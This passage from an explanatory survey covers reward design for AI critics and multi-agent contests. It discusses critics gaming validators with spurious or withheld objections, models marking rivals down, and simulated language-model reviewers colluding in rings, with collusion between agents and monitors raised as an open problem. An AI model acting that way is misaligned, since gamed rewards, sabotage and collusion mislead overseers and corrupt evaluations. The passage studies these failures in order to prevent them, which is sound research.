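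Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, check part of the reasoning cheaply. When a program fails, their critic learns to name the type of failure, such as a timeout or a missing library, which the system reads from the error log. They also limit the harm a bad critic can do to the solver. For each group of eight programs, the solver learns from

test result + α × ρ × critic's score

where the first and last terms are measured relative to the group, α is a fixed weight and ρ is the correlation between the critic's ranking of the programs and the test results. If the two are unrelated, ρ is near zero and the critic's scores hardly count. On six programming benchmarks, this raised a Qwen model's average from 44.9, with training on test results alone, to 48.3.

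### Bugs caught and bugs invented

Even an honest critic has to decide how sure it should be before it objects. OpenAI studied this choice with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviewed code written by ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) explains that contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would get high ratings. The contractors could easily tell whether a critique had found the bug, because they had put it there.

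On code with bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a contractor who read the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second contractors did so for only 6% of supposedly flawless answers. The comparison is skewed in CriticGPT's favour because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. Some contractors may also have believed false objections. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after reading about bugs that didn't exist.

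CriticGPT invented bugs and quibbled less than ChatGPT did, but much more than people. Critiques that listed more problems caught more real bugs and also contained more false ones. To control this balance, the team generated 28 critiques of each answer and kept the one with the highest

predicted human rating + w × number of problems listed

Suppose one critique lists two problems and has a predicted rating of 2.0, and another lists four and has a predicted rating of 1.7. At w = 0.1 the shorter critique wins 2.2 to 2.1, and at w = 0.2 the longer one wins 2.5 to 2.4. The team didn't know which balance would produce the best ChatGPT, because finding out would have required collecting data and training separately for each setting. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer false ones.

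OpenAI's later code reviewer leans toward caution. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, chose to miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want the reviewer to make the comments with the highest value of

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

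Suppose fixing a real bug early saves an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment is then worth making if it has at least a 21% chance of being correct. If the fix would save only four minutes, the comment isn't worth making even if it is certain to be correct.

Developers changed their code after 52.7% of this reviewer's comments. This rate is only a rough measure of accuracy, since developers may follow bad advice or ignore good advice.

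Trębacz and colleagues make the opposite choice when a checker's verdicts train a model that writes code, accepting more false alarms to catch more errors, though they warn that the model may become overly cautious. As in the debate experiments, what the solver learns depends on whether false alarms lower the rewards for right answers more than those for wrong ones.

### Rewarding critics for better revisions

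Another approach lets the solver revise its answer after reading the critique, and rewards the critic if the new answer is correct. A false objection earns nothing by itself, and the critic loses its reward if the solver follows the objection and changes a correct answer to a wrong one. Because the reward depends on tests or an answer key, the two models can't collude by agreeing on a wrong answer.

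Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, used this reward to train a critic called CTRL on programming problems. On one set of difficult problems, the solver alone succeeded 7.9% of the time. When it revised its programs using critiques from a version of CTRL trained only on examples, the success rate rose to 8.4%. These revisions fixed some programs but broke more than a third of those that already worked. After further training of CTRL with reinforcement learning, the success rate rose to 11.8%, and revisions broke about a ninth of the working programs.

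Yet the critic had barely improved at telling working programs from broken ones. Its macro-F1 score on this task rose from 68.6 to 69.1 out of 100.

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with a small model on school mathematics. When the critic earned 1 for a correct revised answer and 0 for a wrong one, it became too cautious and encouraged the solver to leave mistakes alone. They then tried a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.2 for leaving a correct answer correct and 0 otherwise. With this reward, the critic corrected more mistakes but put more correct answers at risk. Each reward made the critic better at judging one kind of answer, correct or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

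A simple calculation shows how the second reward encourages risky advice. Suppose the critic thinks an answer is wrong with probability p. Its advice would correct a wrong answer 30% of the time and spoil a correct one 30% of the time. Under the first reward, giving advice is worthwhile when

0.3p > 0.3(1 − p)

or when p is above one half. Under the second reward, spoiling a correct answer costs the critic only 0.2, so giving advice is worthwhile when

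0.3p > 0.3 × 0.2(1 − p)

This holds whenever p is above one sixth, so the critic should advise changes even to answers that are probably correct.

*ReCrit* (2026) addresses this by adding a large penalty for turning a correct answer into a wrong one. In the example, a penalty of 1 raises the threshold from one sixth to about 0.55.

Xi and colleagues solved the problem by training the critic in two stages. In the first, they rewarded it only for correctly judging whether the answer was right. In the second, they rewarded it mostly for the revised answer and partly for its verdict. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics.

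| Critic | Solver's accuracy after revision | Critic's accuracy at telling right from wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – |
| Trained on example critiques | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| Rewarded for the revised answer, as in CTRL | 53.9% | 71.4% |
| Trained in two stages | 58.4% | 85.2% |

The two parts of the reward partly offset each other's weaknesses. The reward for the verdict discourages the critic from attacking correct answers, while the reward for the revision discourages it from inventing flaws, which give the solver nothing useful to fix. However, a capable solver may find its real mistake just because the critic told it to look again, and the critic then earns full reward for a false explanation.

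### What a check can miss

Validators make mistakes, and training teaches critics to find them. An eight-sentence biography in *RLAC* contained about 27 facts. If a validator wrongly marks 1% of true facts as false, and these errors are independent, about 24% of flawless biographies of that length would contain at least one fact that the validator would reject. A critic that learned to recognise such facts could win on those biographies.

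One way to find such errors is to give the validator answers that are certainly correct. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) rewrites a known correct answer in an equivalent form, as one might write 1/2 as 0.5. If a validator rejects the new version, it has made a mistake, and nobody has to judge the case by hand.

Critics may also learn to raise only objections that are easy to confirm. *RLAC* asked its critic for the "most clearly verifiable" factual error, but a biography can mislead readers by leaving something out even if every sentence is true. CriticGPT learned to ignore many kinds of error that were rare among the bugs contractors had planted. Solvers can also adapt by making fewer claims. When *RLAC* stopped training the critic, a high share of the solver's facts were still correct, but the solver included fewer correct facts than it had before any training.

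Checking whether an objection is true is also not enough, because a true objection may be too trivial to matter. In the test by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It often treated harmless choices of notation, or leaving out steps that mathematicians normally omit, as serious errors. The second model in *DeepSeekMath-V2* partly guards against this by also considering whether the problems justify the score.

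Stricter checks can discourage critics from raising true objections. Suppose experts scored a proof 0.5 out of 1 because of a subtle gap, and the second model recognises the gap as real only 30% of the time. A critic that gives the correct score and reports the gap earns 0.3 on average. If it instead calls the proof perfect, its score is off by half a point, but it earns 0.5 if the second model accepts that report. The critic therefore does better by not reporting the gap. Penalties for rejected objections have the same effect, as does requiring critics to locate a flaw when the argument is too obscure for anyone to find it.

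Rewarding a critic for better revisions can also discourage valid objections that the solver can't act on. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models followed the same critiques more closely than smaller ones and improved their writing more. A demanding objection may therefore earn no reward, even if it is correct, because the solver is too weak to use it.

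### Where no validator exists

No program can confirm an objection to an essay, a research plan or most long reports. The developer can instead plant flaws, as the CriticGPT team did, so that at least one objection is known to be true. Planting flaws takes a lot of work, and planted flaws may differ from natural ones. The developer also needs answers that experts have judged sound, to measure how often a critic attacks good work.

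A second model can also review objections, which is often easier than finding flaws in the first place. *DeepSeekMath-V2* eventually used this to label new proofs without human help:

1. The critic examines each proof several times.
2. The second model reviews each critique that reports a problem several times, and the critique stands if most of these reviews confirm it.
3. The proof gets the lowest score that any critique gave it, provided enough critiques with that score stand.
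4. If no reported problem stands, the proof gets full marks. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and the researchers found that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements. But both models had already been trained on experts' ratings. Repeated reviews also don't help much if the second model makes the same mistake every time.

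*DeepSeekMath-V2* also rewards the solver for criticising its own proof. The solver's reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a score for its self-assessment. If the proof is worthless, the solver gets 0.24 for rating it as worthless and explaining the real problems, and nothing for rating it as perfect. This gives the solver some incentive to reveal mistakes that the critic might otherwise have to find, although the reward still depends on the critic scoring the proof correctly.

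Kim and colleagues worked on creative writing and research reports, which have no expert score to predict. Their judge, another AI model, reads the first draft, the critique and the revision together and gives a score from 1 to 10, based on whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the solver followed the advice and whether that part of the text improved. A critic with 8 billion parameters trained with this reward was more useful than an untrained one with 120 billion. Training the critic and solver in turn raised the solver's score on a writing benchmark from 72.3 to 76.7.

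It seems important to judge the revision as well as the critique. When Kim and colleagues replaced a smaller critic with a larger one, a judge that hadn't seen the revisions rated the critiques higher, but the solver's revisions improved little on average. So high ratings for critiques, like the 0.96 in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, don't guarantee that the critiques are useful.

In all of these methods, the critic can still learn to exploit the model that checks its objections. A developer can watch for this by having experts examine a random sample of the accepted objections and tracking how many are false as training continues. Experts should also examine some of the rejected objections, since these would include true ones that are hard to prove.

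## Changing the contest to weaken the motive for sabotage

A validator can stop a critic from winning with a false objection, but it can't stop a reviewer from giving a rival an unfairly low mark or an agent from interfering with a rival's work. To discourage this, a developer can reduce how much an agent gains when a rival loses. Most designs for this come from economics and research on peer review, and researchers have tried few of them on AI.

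### Smaller prizes

Lazear proposed reducing sabotage by narrowing the gap between the winner's pay and the loser's. A developer could copy this by giving a critic half a point instead of a full point when the judge rejects the solver's answer, but this would have no effect under many common training methods.

One of these methods, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has a model make several attempts at the same task and scores each attempt as

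(its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards vary. Suppose a critic makes four attempts, of which two earn 1 and two earn 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the winning attempts score +1 and the losing ones score −1. If a win is worth only half a point, both figures fall to 0.25 and the scores stay the same.

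*ViRA* (2026), a paper on AI agents that examine very large images, proves that multiplying a group's rewards by any positive number leaves the scores unchanged. A tiny prize therefore affects the scores as much as a large one. For example, if eleven of twelve attempts earn the same reward and the twelfth earns less, the twelfth scores −3.32 however small the difference is. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) contains a similar proof for agents whose individual interests conflict with the group's.

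Some methods, including Dr. GRPO, one of the variants compared in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), subtract only the mean. The Qwen experiment also used this kind of training. With these methods, halving the prize halves every score, so the critic learns the same behaviour more slowly.

A smaller prize changes what the critic learns only if another part of the reward stays the same size. In the earlier example, where rejected objections incurred a fixed penalty of 0.5, a critic facing a correct answer did better to stay silent when the prize was one point and to attack when it was two, with the switch at 1.4. GRPO preserves this effect because, as Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) explain in *CorrGRPO*, it adds up the parts of a reward before dividing. *GDPO* (2026) and *MO-GRPO* (2025) describe methods that rescale each part separately before adding them,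 which would restore the prize to full size. A developer using one of these methods would have to shrink the prize after rescaling.

The developer also has to shrink the prize early, because a smaller prize can work only while the critic still sometimes stays silent. Once the critic objects in every attempt, each attempt earns either the prize or the penalty, and with only two possible rewards, GRPO gives the same scores whatever the sizes of the rewards. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a training run collapsed even though researchers gradually cut the weight of a troublesome reward. The paper attributes the collapse to that reward still supplying most of the differences within each group.

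Smaller prizes also discourage some true objections. Suppose the judge upholds a subtle but true objection only a quarter of the time, and a critic who stays silent earns nothing. If the prize for an upheld objection is 2 and the penalty for a rejected one is 0.5, raising the objection earns 0.125 on average. If the prize drops to 1, raising it loses 0.125 on average. The debate-training experiments didn't vary the prize, so the case for shrinking it rests on theory and on experiments with people.

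### Paying against a fixed standard

A developer can remove the gain from a rival's loss, rather than just shrink it, by rewarding each agent for its own results. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld discusses tournaments in which people submit programs to play games against each other, and organisers usually reward the top-ranked program. He imagines that a program occasionally gets the chance to lower its opponent's score by 100 points without changing its own score or being caught. If the organisers pay a dollar per point, the program has no reason to do this. If they pay by rank, it always does, and may even give up a little of its own score to do so.

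As in the economists' models, the motive weakens as more contestants join. But if only two programs have a realistic chance of winning and they can recognise each other, their matches against each other become two-player contests again. Oesterheld suspects that spite matters little in the simple games most tournaments have used, because those games offer few ways to hurt an opponent without losing much oneself, though more complex games probably offer more.

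Rewarding programs by rank also encourages them to take risks. A program that scores 100 one time in ten and 0 otherwise averages only 10, but if only first place earns a reward, it may do better than a program that always scores 90. A fixed reward per point removes this incentive too.

Oesterheld considers payment per point impractical for human tournaments. Organisers would be paying people just for entering, and charging an entry fee could make the tournament subject to gambling law. A developer training models avoids these problems but has to measure the quality of each answer.

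The little evidence from AI comes mainly from Kenton and colleagues' side experiment with an answer key. Nobody has yet run the simulated conference with a fixed cutoff.

The motive for sabotage can return even after organisers stop ranking contestants. Oesterheld warns that if outsiders publish their own table of results, the prestige of topping it can make spite worthwhile again. A developer who rewards several interacting agents by a fixed standard, but keeps only the highest scorer for further training, would create the same problem.

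### Keeping reviewers' marks out of their own results

When models are rewarded for rank and mark each other's work, excluding their marks for themselves does not stop them from gaining by marking rivals down. In *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), twelve language models answered questions and marked one another from 1 to 10. The average marks from other models had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy on a test of truthfulness, compared with 0.54 for the models' marks for themselves. But the models were not rewarded for their rank. If they had been, a model averaging 7.0 could have overtaken a rival averaging 7.2 by giving it a 1 instead of an 8, which would have lowered the rival's average to about 6.6.

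In this setting, a rule is strategyproof if no reviewer can change the result for their own work by changing the marks they give. The usual way to achieve this is to split the contestants into groups.

Suppose models A, B, C and D mark each other's work, which deserves 9, 8, 7 and 4 out of 10 respectively, and the two with the highest average marks win. If they all mark honestly, A and B win. But if C gives B a 4, B's average falls to 6.7 and C takes second place with 7.

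Now suppose the developer puts A and C in one pair and B and D in the other. Each pair marks only the other pair, and the higher-scoring model in each pair wins. With honest marks, A and B win again. C's marks still help decide between B and D, but C competes only with A, and B and D mark them both. C therefore gains nothing by lying.

The drawback is that A and B can land in the same pair, which happens in one of the three possible splits. One of them must then lose, while C wins the other pair despite deserving a lower mark than either. With 40 models split into two halves and one winner from each, the best two land in the same half 49% of the time.

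The loss is smaller when there are many winners and the number from each group can vary. In *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment*, Aziz, Lev and colleagues (2016) use the points a group receives from reviewers in other groups to decide how many winners it gets. Every reviewer gives out the same total number of points, all to other groups, so no reviewer can change their own group's share. In one example, 18 candidates in three groups compete for six places, and the reviewers agree that four of the best six are in one group and two in another. Taking two winners from each group would leave out two of the best six, but their method selects all six.

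Aziz and colleagues also simulated a research funder choosing 30 of 130 proposals, with the applicants as reviewers. The reviewers made random errors but didn't lie. The method picked about one more proposal from outside the top group than ordinary scoring did on average, and two more in the worst case.

Splitting reviewers into groups also limits which papers each can review. Xu, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review* (2018), using 911 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. They divided the authors and papers into two groups, with no author having papers in both, and assigned each group to review the other's papers. The average match between reviewers' expertise and the papers fell by 11.4%. A random split reduced it by about the same amount, so most of the decline probably came from having half as many reviewers to choose from.

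Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues (2022), in *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning*, calculated how much partitioning can worsen the match between reviewers and papers. If each paper needs k reviews and there are two groups, the match is at worst (k + 1)/(2k + 1) as good as the best possible one, which is four-sevenths for three reviews. With 2k + 1 groups, or seven for three reviews, the best possible match can be kept, but the organisers then have to choose winners separately within each small group, which makes the results less reliable. Copies of a single model all have the same expertise, so the loss in match quality should matter mainly when the reviewers are different models.

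The Cooperative AI Foundation similarly proposes splitting the programs in a game tournament into two groups. Each program plays only programs in the other group, and the organisers rank each group separately. With 40 entrants, each program meets 20 opponents instead of 39, which increases the random error in its average score by about 40%.

Ranking critics only against other critics removes just the motive that comes from ranking. In a debate, a critic's score rises when the solver's falls, so the critic would still have a reason to attack correct answers.

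Putting models in separate groups may also encourage collusion. In a single pool, a model that gives an ally a generous mark risks being overtaken by that ally. If the two are in different groups, the generous mark doesn't lower the model's own rank, and the ally can mark it generously in return.

In a pilot, the US National Science Foundation gave bonus points to a reviewer's own proposal when the reviewer's rankings agreed with the consensus. Aziz and colleagues object that this rewards reviewers for guessing what others will say instead of giving their honest opinion. Copies of the same AI model would be especially good at predicting each other's marks, including incorrect ones.

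None of these studies tested a split on AI reviewers with something to gain, though Margalit and colleagues name it as a possible next step for their system.

### Shared rewards and collusion

If agents share a reward, damaging a partner's work also hurts the saboteur. Suppose the two workers from the earlier contest model split their total output equally instead of competing for a prize. Neither gains from sabotage, but each keeps only half of any extra output, so each chooses an effort of 0.5 when 1 would be best. The surplus per worker is still higher than in the best contest, at 0.38 compared with 0.17 when sabotage is three times as burdensome as effort. With five workers, the best contest produces more surplus than sharing does. Each worker who shares keeps only a fifth of any extra output, so effort falls to 0.2 and the surplus per worker is 0.18, compared with 0.41 in the contest.

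Models in training have no aversion to effort, but a shared reward contains less information about what each one contributed, and sometimes none. If GRPO compares two attempts that share a reward of 0.8, the mean is also 0.8, so both get an advantage of zero.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove a more general result. Suppose an attempt's reward depends on the other K − 1 attempts in its group, perhaps because it earns a bonus for being different from them. Subtracting the group's mean then trains the model on

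the attempt's own reward − (its effect on the others' rewards)/(K − 1)

When the group's mean reward is subtracted from each attempt's reward and there are two attempts, lowering the other's reward by a point is worth as much as raising one's own by a point. If the aim is to maximise the group's total reward, raising the others' rewards should count as a gain. Subtracting the mean is therefore harmless only when each attempt's reward is independent of the other attempts.

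To test this, the team trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer opinion questions in the same proportions as people do. An attempt lost reward if it gave the same answer as others in its group. With two attempts per question, GRPO made the model settle on the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. The team's alternative, Team-GRPO, credits each attempt with the change it makes to the group's average reward. This reduced the error to 0.08. Team-GRPO needs no extra model calls when the reward compares attempts in pairs, but it needs an extra judgement for each attempt when a judge scores the whole group together.

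The attempts in this experiment couldn't see or damage each other, so the result is about the training method and doesn't show agents sabotaging each other. Developers of debate systems can avoid the problem by comparing critics only with critics from separate debates on the same question, as the Qwen team did.

Partly sharing the reward doesn't help in a two-player debate. If the solver earns r and the critic earns 1 − r plus a fraction β of the solver's reward, the critic's total is

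1 − (1 − β)r

No value of β gives the critic a reason to prefer the truth. Below 1, the critic still gains by lowering r, so partial sharing only shrinks the prize. At β = 1, it has no reason to do anything. Above 1, it gains when the solver wins, whether or not the answer is right.

Collusion can also happen in an ordinary contest. In the two-worker model with a prize spread that gives D = 0.5, effort and sabotage cost each worker 0.17. If both agree to do nothing, each still wins half the time and avoids that cost, but the employer gets no output. Among people, such agreements seem to depend on the participants expecting to deal with each other again, since talking no longer reduced sabotage in the last round of Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment.

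Language models reliably kept their agreements in Li and colleagues' simulated conference. Reviewers in a ring gave allies' papers the top score about 95% of the time, and did so about as often when told to count only their own acceptances. Agents that chose their own allies also kept most of their agreements.

Assigning reviewers at random makes collusion harder. In a conference of 50 agents with four reviewers per paper, a member of a five-agent ring has about a 30% chance of getting at least one ally as a reviewer. With 1,000 agents, the chance is 1.6%. Li and colleagues also simulated a ring of 20 among 10,000 reviewers, whose members calculated their best choices. Collusion got 0.24% of the ring's papers accepted under random assignment, but 71% when the conference granted 30% of members' requests to review an ally. Ignoring the highest and lowest score for each paper removed about a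 third of a ring's advantage in small pools.

Random assignment has no effect on a solver and critic trained together, because they always meet, unless the developer draws each critic from a larger pool of different models. UK AISI lists preventing collusion between AI agents and the systems that monitor them as an open problem. It says that AI agents may be able to show each other their code or reasoning, which would make their promises more credible than people's, and that they may coordinate in ways people don't expect. It also asks what "independent" has to mean for models that are supposed to check each other.

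### Changing who speaks last

The critic in the Qwen experiment learned to agree with the solver at first and save its attack for the end. The team has suggested two changes to discourage this but has not yet reported testing either.

One change is to have both sides write their final statements at the same time. The critic would no longer see the solver's closing argument before finishing its own, but it could still make a new accusation that the solver had no chance to answer. The developer could tell the judge to ignore objections that first appear in a final statement, but the judge would then also ignore an honest critic who points out a mistake the solver introduced in its last reply.

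The other suggestion is to penalize the critic heavily when the solver shows that an objection is spurious. Like the penalty for rejected objections described earlier, this can make it better for the critic to stay silent when the answer is correct.

But the solver also has a reason to call true objections spurious, since this may win back votes and carries no penalty for the solver. If the critic's penalty for a rejected objection is large, the solver can deter it from raising true ones. Suppose the judge upholds 80% of true objections and believes the solver about the other 20%. With a penalty of 3, a true objection earns the critic 0.2 on average. If the solver learns to persuade the judge to reject 30% of true objections, each one loses the critic 0.2 on average, and the critic does better by letting wrong answers pass. With a penalty of 1, a true objection would still earn 0.4.

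The developer could also penalize the solver for wrongly calling an objection spurious. If the solver gains a point when the judge agrees that an objection is spurious and loses a point otherwise, it loses 0.4 points on average by disputing a true objection, even at the 30% success rate. It gains 0.2 points on average by disputing a false one if the judge agrees with it 60% of the time. But if the solver learned to fool the judge about more than half of true objections, it would gain by disputing every one. The Qwen team doesn't know whether such fixes will produce a reliable debate or just expose subtler failures one after another.

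### Matching the designs to the harms

Changing the rewards may not be enough to protect an agent's work. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, the agents that were shut out of a slot they needed could have had a reason to interfere even without a prize for finishing first. Giving agents separate tools and workspaces would remove the opportunity to interfere, but would also make it harder for them to help each other.

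| Harm | Designs that reduce it | Designs that can make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious objections | A smaller prize with a fixed penalty for rejected objections; a penalty when the solver exposes one; simultaneous final statements | A bounty without a penalty; letting the critic speak last |
| Marking rivals down | Fixed standards; groups that judge only each other; shared rewards | Ranking by peers in a single pool, especially a small one |
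| Damage to a rival's work | Fixed standards; shared rewards; separate workspaces | Large prizes for finishing first; scarce tools or slots that agents must share |
| Collusion | Constant-sum rewards; random assignment from a large pool | Shared rewards; letting reviewers choose whose work they judge; groups that judge only each other |
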